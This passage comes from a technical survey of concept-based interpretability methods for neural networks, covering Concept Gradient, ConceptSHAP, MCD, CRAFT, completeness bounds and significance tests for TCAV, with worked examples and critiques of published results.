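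It is also weak evidence that the network rediscovered the grades. The two Gleason scores determine the grade by a fixed rule. For example, a total of 6 or less is grade 1, 3 followed by 4 is grade 2, and 4 followed by 3 is grade 3. A layer that only passes the scores on might let a classifier recover the grades, even if the network never groups patients that way. Fitting the same classifiers to the raw inputs, or to a network with random weights, would show how much training added. The link to death is weak evidence for a similar reason. TCAR groups patients by their actual outcomes, so it would find more high grades among those who died regardless of what the head had learned.

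### Concept vectors for curved boundaries

An appendix to the paper describes a way to bring the head back in. The gradient of the density, ∇ρ, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so Crabbé and van der Schaar propose using it as a local concept vector. The concept sensitivity becomes

S(x) = ∇ρ(f(x))·∇h(f(x))

With a linear kernel, ∇ρ is the same everywhere, and the formula gives the ordinary sensitivity for an unscaled difference-of-means CAV. With a Gaussian kernel, each input has its own concept vector.

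These are the values in the four-cluster example with γ = 1/4, for one picture slightly inward from each corner. The last column uses a different head, which separates big cats from other animals with the logit 3 − a₁.

| Picture | Local concept vector | Sensitivity, tiger logit | Sensitivity, zebra logit | Sensitivity, big-cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (2, 2) | (−0.061, −0.061) | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.061 |
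| Zebra (4, 4) | (0.061, 0.061) | −0.12 | 0.12 | −0.061 |
| Lion (2, 4) | (0.061, −0.061) | 0 | 0 | −0.061 |
| Cow (4, 2) | (−0.061, 0.061) | 0 | 0 | 0.061 |

The vectors for the tiger and the zebra point in opposite directions, which is impossible with a single CAV. Stripes count towards "tiger" in the tiger picture and towards "zebra" in the zebra picture. The score also depends on the head, because it is zero wherever moving along the local vector doesn't change the output.

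But a nonzero score doesn't prove that the concept matters. Suppose again that adding stripes, which turns a lion into a tiger and a cow into a zebra, changes only a₂. The big-cat logit depends only on a₁, so stripes have no effect on it, yet all four sensitivities in the last column are nonzero. The gradient of the density points towards places where striped examples are relatively more common, and moving in that direction can change other properties of the animal.

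The size of the sensitivity is also hard to interpret because it depends on the kernel. Doubling γ to 1/2 triples every nonzero sensitivity in the table. With γ = 1/2, the local vector is about ten times shorter at the tiger corner than at (2, 2), because the density is nearly flat near its peak. A typical tiger would then seem far less sensitive to stripes than an unusual one, even with a linear head. Scaling each vector to length one would remove this effect, but the direction is unreliable where the gradient is close to zero.

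Unlike TCAR, the extension therefore gives a score that depends on the output again, but this score needs to be tested separately against the effect of changing the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments on class importance used TCAR, not the extension. Other methods also use a local concept vector, but they compute it as the gradient of a learned concept function rather than of a density.

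## Differentiating the output with respect to a nonlinear concept

The extension in CAR's appendix gives each input its own concept vector, but the size of its scores depends on the kernel. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) proposed Concept Gradient (CG), whose scores have a definite unit. The analyst trains a function g to predict the concept's level from a layer's activations, and CG estimates how much the output changes per unit of that level. The function can be nonlinear, even a neural network, as long as it is differentiable.

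### The chain rule

Suppose a layer has a single neuron with activation a, so the output is y = h(a) and the concept level is c = g(a). By the chain rule,

dy/dc = (dy/da)·(da/dc) = h′(a)/g′(a)

because da/dc is the inverse of dc/da wherever dc/da isn't zero.

For example, if the output is h(a) = a² and the concept is c = g(a) = a³, then at a = 2 their slopes are 4 and 12, so CG is 1/3. Differentiating directly with respect to c gives the same result, since the output is c^(2/3) and its derivative, (2/3)c^(−1/3), is 1/3 at c = 8. TCAV's sensitivity would be 4, because it measures the change in output per unit of activation, not per unit of the concept.

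With many neurons, there are many ways to raise the concept. Let r be the movement of the activations per unit of concept. The concept rises at the right rate if ∇g·r = 1, and the solutions are

r = ∇g/‖∇g‖² + u

where u is any vector perpendicular to ∇g. The output changes at the rate ∇h·r, which depends on u. CG sets u to zero, which gives the shortest possible movement:

CG(a) = ∇g(a)·∇h(a) / ‖∇g(a)‖²

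The general form is ∇g†∇h, where † stands for the pseudo-inverse, which extends the matrix inverse to matrices that have no inverse. This form also covers several concepts at once, although Bai and colleagues got better results by scoring each concept separately.

### The shortest movement

*Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh et al., 2023), the published version of the paper, illustrates this choice with a layer that stores colour in a₁ and shape in a₂, and an output of a₁ − a₂. Raising colour by one unit with shape fixed raises the output by 1. If shape also rose by α, the output would change by 1 − α. CG gives 1 because the shortest movement that raises colour by one unit leaves shape unchanged.

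But this depends on how the layer stores the two properties. Suppose a₁ held colour plus shape, and a₂ held shape. Colour would then be a₁ − a₂ and the same output would be a₁ − 2a₂, so CG would be (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The shortest movement that raises colour by one unit would be (0.5, −0.5), which would also lower shape by half a unit. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that CG depends on the representation and leave developing a method that avoids this to future work.

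The earlier four-animal example shows both the strength and the weakness of CG. The function g(a) = (a₁ − 3)(a₂ − 3)/4 equals 1 at the tiger and zebra corners and −1 at the lion and cow corners. For the tiger logit, CG is 2 at the tiger corner and −2 at the zebra corner. These signs match those from CAR's extension, but unlike that extension, CG also gets the size right, since turning a lion into a tiger raises g by 2 and the tiger logit by 4. But at the lion corner, the shortest movement is (1, −1), towards the centre of the square. This movement leaves the tiger logit unchanged, so CG is 0, even though adding stripes to the lion would raise that logit.

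### Linear concepts and units

If g is linear, g(a) = v·a + b, its gradient is v everywhere and

CG(a) = v·∇h(a)/‖v‖² = S/‖v‖

where S is TCAV's concept sensitivity. The two scores always have the same sign, so a count of positive scores gives the ordinary TCAV score. But ‖v‖ differs between concepts, so CG can rank concepts differently.

Bai and colleagues give an example with two concepts, x₁ and x₂, and an output of 0.1x₁ + x₂. The hidden layer stores a₁ = 0.01x₁ and a₂ = x₂, so the head computes 10a₁ + a₂.

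| Concept | In terms of activations | Sensitivity, S | CG | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100a₁ | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x₂ | a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

x₁ is one tenth as important as x₂, but the sensitivities make it look ten times as important. A one-unit change in a₁ corresponds to a 100-unit change in the concept, and only CG accounts for this.

The correction is useful if the concept has a natural unit, such as micrometres for the perimeter of a cell. "Striped" has no such unit, so the scale of g depends on how the analyst trains it. As *Probing the Probes* points out, if a linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights has no finite solution, and v grows without limit. CG would then keep shrinking during training even if the direction of v had settled.

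### Where the concept function is flat

CG has ∇g once in the numerator and squared in the denominator, so making ∇g ten times shorter makes the score ten times larger. In the example with a² and a³, CG is 2/(3a), which is 1/3 at a = 2 but about 67 at a = 0.01. The large value is the correct derivative, because the concept barely changes with a there, but it describes only a minute change in the concept. At a = 0, ∇g is zero and so is its pseudo-inverse, so the score drops to 0.

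Flat regions are common for yes-or-no concepts. If g ends in a sigmoid and returns a probability p, it saturates like a class probability, and its gradient contains the same factor p(1 − p). Other things being equal, a striped picture with p = 0.99 would get a score about 25 times that of a borderline one with p = 0.5. Using the concept's logit instead of p removes this factor.

Counting signs, as Bai and colleagues do for most of their class scores, prevents a few very large values from dominating, but it doesn't help if the gradient is so small that fitting errors determine its direction, and hence the sign. Bai and colleagues also tried averaging CG over eight slightly perturbed copies of each input, which gave similar results, with a marginal improvement in the early layers.

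### Training the concept function

Some concepts have a formula that can serve as g. For the rest, Bai and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the network under study to predict concept labels instead of classes. They freeze all the weights, then unfreeze the last layer, train it and measure accuracy on held-out data. They unfreeze the preceding layer as well and repeat, moving back one layer at a time until accuracy stops improving. They take both gradients with respect to the input to the unfrozen layers. The layers before these are identical in the two networks, so g and the head receive the same activations.

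This procedure looks for the latest layer that still contains enough information about the concept. Earlier layers contain more information that the head may not use, which gives g more ways to predict the concept. Bai and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and found that the gradients of g varied more when fine-tuning started at an earlier layer. A nonlinear g also needs more concept examples than a CAV to avoid overfitting.

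### The sine experiment

In the 2022 version, Bai and colleagues tested CG on a problem with a known answer. The two inputs, x₁ and x₂, ranged from −1.65 to 1.65. The concepts were c₁ = sin(0.5388x₁) and c₂ = sin(0.9198x₂), and the output was 0.3633c₁ + 0.2271c₂. The correct scores are therefore 0.3633 and 0.2271 for every pair of inputs. They trained one small network to predict the output and two others to predict the concepts.

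CG's mean squared error was 0.0036. CAVs from three hidden layers had errors of 0.035, 0.056 and 0.066. For comparison, always giving both concepts a score of zero would produce an average error of 0.092.

The result confirms that CG can recover a derivative through learned functions, but the comparison with CAVs isn't quite fair. The correct answer is a change per unit of concept, while a sensitivity is a change per unit of activation, so a CAV could have a large error even for a linear concept. Dividing each sensitivity by ‖v‖ would have shown how much of CG's advantage came from the nonlinear g. The range of inputs also happens to suit CG, because the second sine peaks just outside it, at x₂ = 1.71, and near that peak CG would have to divide one tiny gradient by another. The published version omits this experiment.

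### Attributes of birds

The main test used CUB, the bird dataset from the tests of CAR, with the same 112 attributes as concepts. For each bird, Bai and colleagues ranked the concepts by score and compared the top 30 with the annotated attributes. They call the result recall@30. A random ranking would score roughly 0.3. The results changed considerably between the two versions of the paper:

| Network | 2022: TCAV | 2022: CG | 2023, single images: CAV | 2023, single images: CG | 2023, classes: TCAV | 2023, classes: CG |
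|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The 2022 table presents 0.61 to 0.73 as TCAV's best results, but these may not come from its best layer. The table's gaps between CG and TCAV are 25 to 36 percentage points, while the introduction to the same version says CG's best recall@30 beats the best CAV result by only 6%. The 6% seems to come from the plots of recall by layer. According to the text, the best CAV result equals the worst CG result, and the CG plots in Bai and colleagues' first version start at about 0.85. A best CAV result of around 0.92 would give the 6% but contradict the table. The introduction also reports a 30% gain averaged over layers, which is close to the table's average gap of 29 points.

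In the published version, the introduction reports gains of 7.9% for single images and 21.7% for classes, which match the average differences in the table, in percentage points. But the paper doesn't explain why CG's recall fell so much. The labels may have changed. Concept models reached about 97% accuracy in a 2022 test but only 79% in the main results of 2023, which would make sense if the new labels described individual photographs. But the appendix says that all photographs of a species share the same labels.

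The formula for recall is also unclear. As printed in 2023, it divides the number of matches by the number of concepts selected. Each bird has 30 to 40 attributes, so recall@50 could be at most 0.8, yet the paper reports up to 0.96.

The chain rule contributes little to CG's lead over CAVs in this test. In the published version, Bai and colleagues replaced CG with the plain product ∇g·∇h, and recall@30 for single images fell only from 0.612 to 0.601. Recall for classes stayed at 0.783, as it had to, because the class score counts signs and CG has the same sign as the product. Most of the gain must therefore come from the fine-tuned g.

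### Presence or influence

As in the tests of TCAR, the bird annotations record which concepts are present, not how much each one influences the prediction. Bai and colleagues nevertheless describe them as ground truth for how relevant each concept is to the prediction. CG uses the head, but it could still score perfectly on this benchmark with a classifier that ignored the attributes.

To see why, suppose g predicts "black wings" by adding up the classifier's probabilities for all species listed as having black wings. This concept model is accurate if the classifier is accurate and every bird of a species has the same labels. Suppose also that the layer is the logits. Raising the crow logit shifts probability towards crows, so it raises g if crows are listed as having black wings and lowers it if they aren't. CG for the crow logit is therefore positive for exactly the attributes crows are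 listed as having, so recall is perfect.

The argument would work just as well if the attribute lists were random, so a useful control would be to shuffle the lists among the species and retrain g. If recall stayed high, the test would be measuring knowledge of the species rather than the role of the attributes.

Another experiment, on 1,700 heart attack patients, has a similar problem. A network used 112 medical measurements to predict death, and the concepts were complications such as a second heart attack. Bai and colleagues compared the average scores with the medical literature and found that they largely agreed. For example, CG gave chronic heart failure a score of 3.27, while the average CAV sensitivity was −1.26. But CG gave only 1.62 to a rupture of the heart muscle, which is "usually fatal" according to the literature they quote, while the CAV score was 6.52, the highest of all.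 Agreement with the medical literature would show that the network had learned something true about the disease only if we already knew that the scores described the network correctly.

### Information that the network ignores

An accurate g may also rely on different information from the head. Suppose two neurons both store the concept, so a₁ = a₂ for every real input, but the head uses only the first and the output is a₁. These concept functions all make identical predictions on real inputs:

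| Concept function g | CG |
|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 |
| a₂ | 0 |
| 0.1a₁ + 0.9a₂ | 0.12 |
| 2a₂ − a₁ | −0.2 |

The analyst can't choose the function based on accuracy, and the choice can even change the sign of the score. Bai and colleagues initialize g with the network's weights to reduce the risk that redundant information will make CG underestimate a concept's importance.

In their ablations, recall depended on both the architecture and the initial weights of g. With the gradients taken at the pixels, recall@30 was 0.87 to 0.96 when g and the classifier had the same architecture, but 0.49 to 0.62 when they had different ones. An Inception V3 concept model scored 0.87 when it started from the bird classifier's weights but only 0.58 when it started from general ImageNet weights, though its concept accuracy was still 92%, compared with 97%. Bai and colleagues conclude that g should process its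 input similarly to the network. That is plausible, but a g that starts from a bird classifier can also more easily identify the species and infer the attributes from it, which would raise recall for the wrong reason.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network's activations to the steps of any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm. The theorem doesn't apply directly to CG, because CG trains g only to predict the concept. But it is a good reason to run CG on a network with random weights as a control, and to prefer the simplest g that predicts the concept well.

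Keeping the map linear doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron, added to a language model, that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A search for a direction that both encodes gender and controls whether the verb is singular or plural can find one by combining this neuron with the direction that actually controls the verb. The paper also reports similar false features in trained models, found using only linear maps. CG would correctly give gender a score of 0 if g depended only on the extra neuron. But if the plural sentences in the concept examples were mostly about women, g might also depend on the verb direction, making the score nonzero.

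The gradient of a good detector may also be a poor guide to how a concept affects the output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared linear directions for truthfulness and sentiment in language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best steered the output. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between the average activations. These results concern steering rather than attribution, but CG takes its direction from a function trained for detection.

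### Nonlinear concept functions for steering

Several later methods use the gradients of nonlinear concept functions to change what a language model does. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) trains a nonlinear predictor g and averages the matrices ∇g∇gᵀ over the inputs. The predictor responds most along the main eigenvectors of this average. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, a single direction may be enough to represent the concept. For the four animals, the two eigenvalues are equal, so the analyst would see that one direction can't represent "striped". The method then steers with a fixed vector in each layer, so the steering is linear.

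K-Steering, from *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), instead computes a new gradient for each activation vector, using one nonlinear classifier for several behaviours. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) gives its update rule as

a ← a − α∇L(g(a))

where L is a loss that is low when the classifier detects the desired behaviours. Repeating the update lets the activations follow a curved path.

An analyst could adapt this to attribution by following the gradient of g in small steps and recording the change in the output. This would measure a finite effect, as RCAV does, without assuming that every input moves in the same direction. It could still fail where g is flat. From the lion corner, for example, the path leads straight to the centre of the square and stops there, because the gradient of g is zero, without reaching either striped animal.

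## Dividing a prediction among several concepts

A prediction usually depends on several concepts, and an analyst may want to know how much of the zebra logit to credit to "striped" and how much to "savannah". Scores computed separately for each concept don't show this, because overlapping concepts can get credit for the same part of the output, as they did with ICS.

### Separate and joint scores

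Bai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an output y = x₀ + x₁ and two concepts, c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Both concept functions are exact, so the difficulty comes only from the overlap. The gradient of the output is (1, 1), and the gradients of the concepts are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Concept Gradient's single-concept formula gives

- c₀: 1/1 = 1
- c₁: (1 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.09

Bai and colleagues report 1.01 for the second score, but their formula gives 1.09. The general formula gives −9 and 10 when applied to both concepts jointly, because y = −9c₀ + 10c₁.

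Both scores are correct, but they treat the other concept differently. The separate score for c₀ measures the effect of the shortest movement that raises c₀ by one. That movement raises x₀ by one, which also raises c₁ by one. The joint score measures the effect of raising c₀ by one while c₁ stays fixed. This requires x₀ to rise by 1 and x₁ to fall by 10, so the output changes by −9.

Only the joint scores add up to the output when each is multiplied by its concept's level. At x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 0, the output is 1 and both concepts have level 1. The separate scores add up to 2.09 because both concepts get credit for x₀. The joint scores give −9 + 10 = 1, but few people would accept −9 as a sensible share of an output of 1. The joint scores also become more extreme as the concepts become more alike. With c₁ = x₀ + 0.01x₁, they are −99 and 100, while the separate scores stay close to 1.

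In their 2022 experiments on CUB, Bai and colleagues found that joint attribution cut recall@30 from 0.98 to 0.31, no better than a random ranking. They recommend separate scores because these match the human labels better. But recall on this benchmark measures whether a method gives high ranks to the attributes that are present, so it can't show which approach is better. A joint score should be low or even negative for an attribute if the others already carry its information, as with c₀, so a perfect joint method could fail the test. The low recall might also reflect numerical errors, which the joint calculation magnifies when concepts overlap. Distinguishing these explanations would require pictures in which only one attribute changes.

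### Two kinds of completeness

Researchers use "completeness" for two properties. Attribution completeness means that the concepts' contributions, plus a baseline, add up to the output, as pixel contributions do in integrated gradients. Model completeness means that the concept values contain enough information to reproduce the network's outputs.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for the second property. They multiply the activations of each part of an input, such as an image patch or a phrase, by each concept vector and set low values to zero. A small additional network turns these concept values back into activations, which the original head then classifies. The completeness score is

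η = (accuracy from concept values − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

Four concepts reached a score of 0.97 for a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% if guessing is right half the time.

Concepts with a high score may not reproduce the network's individual predictions, because the accuracies are measured against the true labels. Two classifiers that each label 90% of the reviews correctly could disagree on up to 20% of them.

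Yeh and colleagues found the four concepts by searching for vectors that make the completeness score high. People then interpret each vector by looking at the inputs closest to it. This approach, called concept discovery, does not require concept examples, but it may not find the concept an analyst wants to ask about.

### Shapley values over concepts

ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, uses Shapley values to divide the completeness score among the concepts. A concept's share is the amount by which adding it raises the score, averaged over all orders. With two concepts there are two orders, so

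share of c₁ = ½[η(c₁) − η(none)] + ½[η(c₁ and c₂) − η(c₂)]

Suppose the completeness is 0.6 with the first concept alone, 0.5 with the second alone and 0.9 with both. The first concept's share is ½(0.6) + ½(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the second's is ½(0.5) + ½(0.9 − 0.6) = 0.4. The table compares this case with two extremes.

| Relation between the concepts | First alone | Second alone | Both | Shares |
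|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| Useful only together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The second row shows a case from Yeh and colleagues where the output is 1 if exactly one of two independent concepts is present. Each concept is present half the time, so predicting the output from only one concept is no better than guessing.

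Shapley values are the only shares that satisfy four conditions:

- The shares add up to the completeness of the full set.
- Interchangeable concepts get equal shares.
- A concept that never adds anything gets zero.
- The shares for a weighted sum of two completeness scores are the same weighted sum of the shares for each.

The last two rows of the table have identical shares, although removing one concept would eliminate all the completeness in the first of these rows and none in the second. An analyst therefore can't infer from a share what would happen without the concept. Shares also depend on which other concepts are in the set. Adding a third duplicate would lower each share from 1/2 to 1/3 without any change in the network.

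The film-review classifier shows another difference between a share and an effect. Its average output on the test reviews was 0.516. Yeh and colleagues then appended five phrases typical of a concept to every review and recorded the new average.

| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Average output after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1: direct criticism ("worst", "awful") | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2: milder negative wording ("not", "doesn't") | 0.306 | 0.364 |
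| 3: mostly positive remarks about the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4: strong praise ("excellent", "wonderful") | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Concept 2 has the largest share, but concept 1 changes the output far more. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps to identify weakly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. This is plausible, since ConceptSHAP divides accuracy among the concepts rather than the output. The four shares add up to 0.90, but the first condition requires 0.97, so the published numbers aren't an exact division.

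ConceptSHAP is a global method. Its per-class version computes completeness from the inputs of one class, but neither version scores concepts for a single input.

### Splitting the activations into subspaces

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) divides the logit itself. It represents each concept as a subspace, which can span many directions, instead of a single vector. To find these subspaces, the method collects activations from many image locations, groups those that are linear combinations of one another, and uses principal component analysis to find the main directions of each group. One more subspace, the remainder, contains every direction perpendicular to all the concepts.

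Any activation vector a then splits in exactly one way into a part aₗ for each subspace. If the head is linear, with logit w·a + c, the local relevance of concept l is

rₗ = w·aₗ

These relevances add up to the logit minus the constant c. Splitting the weight vector w in the same way gives the global scores. If the subspaces are perpendicular, the global share of concept l is ‖wₗ‖²/‖w‖².

Suppose a layer has four neurons, of which the first two store "striped", the third stores "grass" and the fourth is the remainder:

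| | Striped | Grass | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for "zebra" | (2, 4) | −1 | 2 | |
| Activations of one picture | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Local relevance | 6 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Global share | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1 |

The completeness score of the two concepts is 0.84, the fraction of ‖w‖² outside the remainder. (The squares of the lengths ‖wₗ‖/‖w‖ add up to this score, although Vielhaben and colleagues describe the lengths themselves as doing so.) The global share has no sign, so it doesn't show that grass counts against "zebra". It also doesn't account for how often or how strongly a concept appears in pictures of the class.

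The local relevances add up for any choice of subspaces, even random ones, because the remainder includes whatever the concepts miss. Attribution completeness is therefore no evidence that the concepts are the right ones. The completeness score is more informative. In one ResNet-50, Vielhaben and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 concepts with about 44 dimensions each, or roughly 210 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions, to reach a score of 0.5. A random subspace of this size would score only about 0.1.

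They also report that reaching the same score took an average of 147 one-dimensional concepts from principal component analysis, about 30 times as many as with MCD. MCD's explanations contain fewer concepts, but they use more dimensions in total.

Subspaces that aren't perpendicular can bring back the problem of joint scores. If two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the activations (1, 1) split into (−9, 0) and (10, 1). With weights of (1, 1), the relevances are −9 and 11, which add up to a logit of 2. Forcing the subspaces to be perpendicular prevents such cancellation, but in Vielhaben and colleagues' tests it left only one concept with a notable contribution. Without this constraint, the method could separate a golden retriever's head from its fur.

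MCD's concepts can be hard for people to recognise. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduced HU-MCD, which first cuts the images into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects. HU-MCD then groups the segments' activations and uses MCD's decomposition to compute local and global scores. To process a segment without its surroundings, it masks the rest of the image inside the network's layers, because painting over the surroundings could introduce misleading colours or edges.

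Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people a picture with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts it belonged to.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts rated recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% |
| ACE, an earlier method that scores clusters of segments with TCAV | 43% | 46% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% |

Random choice would give 20%. MCD and HU-MCD use the same decomposition, so the large gap between their scores confirms that contributions can add up without being understandable. The task measured whether people recognise the concepts, not whether they can predict what the network will do. HU-MCD found one concept that an auditor would want to know about: human hands in pictures of the tailed frog.

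Both methods need a layer followed only by linear operations. They also measure each contribution relative to a baseline of zero activations, which may not correspond to any real picture.

### Sobol indices and local maps

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) uses a global score that works with nonlinear heads. It takes crops of images that the network assigned to a class, correctly or not, and writes the crops' activations as the rows of a matrix A. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates A as UWᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W. The columns of W are the concept vectors, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop.

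To score the concepts, CRAFT multiplies each amount by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the head. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = (average variance of the output when only Mᵢ varies) / (variance when all the M vary)

For an output of 3M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the coefficient. An output of −3M₁ + M₂ has the same indices, so the indices, like MCD's global share, do not show whether a concept raises or lowers the output.

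The Sobol indices add up to 1 only if the concepts don't interact. For an output of M₁M₂, both indices are 4/7 and add up to about 1.14, because each includes the whole interaction. They can therefore rank concepts but not divide a prediction among them.

In a comparison covering more than 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance. The logit fell faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. This test somewhat favours the Sobol index because the index already measures how the output responds when concept amounts shrink.

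CRAFT's local explanations map where each concept appears in an image. CRAFT finds the amount of each concept in a new image by solving an optimisation problem, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. It instead uses implicit differentiation, which obtains the derivatives from the conditions the solution must satisfy. An ordinary pixel attribution method can then trace each amount back to the image.

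A ResNet-50 labelled one picture of an astronaut "shovel". The two most influential concepts resembled dirt and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow. The maps show where in the picture the network detected these concepts. Like CAR's maps, these maps explain the concept amounts, not the logit, so the importance still comes from the global score.

A user study compared the two kinds of explanation. Participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions, and Fel and colleagues divided these participants' accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations.

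| Task | Global concepts only | With local maps | Best pixel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Global concepts helped in the first two tasks, unlike in Schrouff and colleagues' study, and the maps provided further benefit. In the third task, which concerned complex failures, no method did better than giving no explanation.

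### When the contributions are guaranteed to add up

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that many concept discovery methods are forms of dictionary learning, which describes activations as combinations of a limited set of vectors. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, September 2026) extended this idea and proved when such methods are complete. In this framework, a concept encoder E turns a layer's activations f(x) into concept values, and a decoder D turns those values back into approximate activations. The head h then computes a reconstructed output, h(D(E(f(x)))).

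Their first result assumes that the head is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the activations by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. Then

lowest possible error from the concept values ≤ error of the reconstructed output ≤ L × error of the reconstructed activations

The first quantity measures model completeness as the error that remains when the best possible function predicts the original output from the concept values. All the errors are root mean squares over a set of inputs, so a small bound doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction for every input.

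The second result concerns attribution completeness. Kůr and colleagues consider three ways of scoring a concept:

- insertion, which adds the concept to a baseline where all concept values are zero;
- occlusion, which sets the concept's value to zero and leaves the others unchanged;
- gradient times input, which multiplies the concept's value by the slope of the output.

If the decoder and head together compute a weighted sum plus a constant, all three rules give the same contributions, which add up exactly to the reconstructed output. Any difference from the original output then comes from the reconstruction. MCD reconstructs the activations exactly, so its contributions add up to the original logit.

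With a nonlinear head or decoder, the rules can disagree. If the output is c₁c₂ and both values are 1, insertion gives each concept 0, while the other two rules give each concept 1. The totals are 0 and 2, but the output is 1. Kůr and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square gap between the total and the reconstructed output is at most

M × √(average of ‖concept values‖⁴)

where M limits how fast the gradient can change.

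They tested how tight these bounds are on a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The error of the reconstructed output was about a quarter of its bound in the last layer before the logits and about a tenth one stage earlier. With a nonlinear decoder, the attribution errors were only about 4 to 8 while their bounds were about 1,700 to 2,700, so the theorem holds there but is too loose to be useful.

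The guarantees don't apply directly to TCAV or CAR, which have no decoder. Kůr and colleagues stress that completeness doesn't show what the concepts mean. An encoder that copied every neuron would reconstruct the activations perfectly without making them easier to understand.

Even with named concepts and an exact decoder, the contributions can be strange. In Bai and colleagues' example, the decoder recovers x₀ as c₀ and x₁ as 10(c₁ − c₀). At x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 0, all three rules give contributions of −9 for c₀ and 10 for c₁, which add up to the output of 1. Occlusion gives −9 because setting c₀ to 0 while keeping c₁ at 1 changes x₁ from 0 to 10. If x₁ never gets that large in real inputs, this contribution depends on the network's output for an input that never occurs.

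## Testing whether a concept score differs from chance

Even two random sets of images give a CAV, because a linear classifier can nearly always separate them in a wide layer. The TCAV score of this CAV can be extreme. Suppose two random sets give the vector (0.6, −0.8) in the first worked example. The sensitivities of the three zebra images are then 2.6, 4.2 and 5.8, so the TCAV score is 1. Swapping the sets reverses the vector and gives a score of 0. The scores are extreme because the three gradients point in similar directions, so many vectors have a dot product of the same sign with all of them.

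A significance test compares a score with the scores expected under a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less.

### TCAV's t-test

Kim and colleagues fit the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept examples but new random examples each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average of the n scores differs from 0.5, using

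t = (average score − 0.5) / (s/√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. They also halve the significance threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test removed misleadingly high scores of "dotted" for zebras.

However, the test mainly measures how consistent the scores are. With 500 runs, an average of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2, t is about 3.4 and p is about 0.001, although 0.53 is hardly different from 0.5. More runs average out the variation due to the random examples, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* explains, but every run uses the same concept examples. Even a fixed set of random images used as the "concept" would probably not have an average score of exactly 0.5, and enough runs would make that difference significant.

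The released code instead runs a t-test between the concept's scores and the scores of random CAVs, with a threshold of 0.05 and no correction (in `plot_results()`). If each random CAV comes from two independently drawn sets of images, every vector is as likely as its reverse. The random scores then average 0.5 in the long run, so the code and the paper compare the concept with the same value. The code also allows all the random CAVs to share one set of images, in which case their average score can differ from 0.5.

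Both versions compare averages, which is a problem when random scores vary widely. Suppose random CAVs have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the concept's scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 500 runs of each, t is about 7, which is highly significant. Yet 80% of the random CAVs score below 0.4 or above 0.6, further from 0.5 than the concept's average.

*TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the interpretability library Captum, also describes its t-test as a comparison with random concepts. But it takes both scores from the same classifier, so the vector for the random images is just the "striped" vector reversed, and the two scores add up to 1 (for example, 0.98 and 0.02). Comparing them amounts to comparing the "striped" scores with 0.5 while counting every run twice, which makes t about 1.4 times too large.

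### RCAV's permutation test

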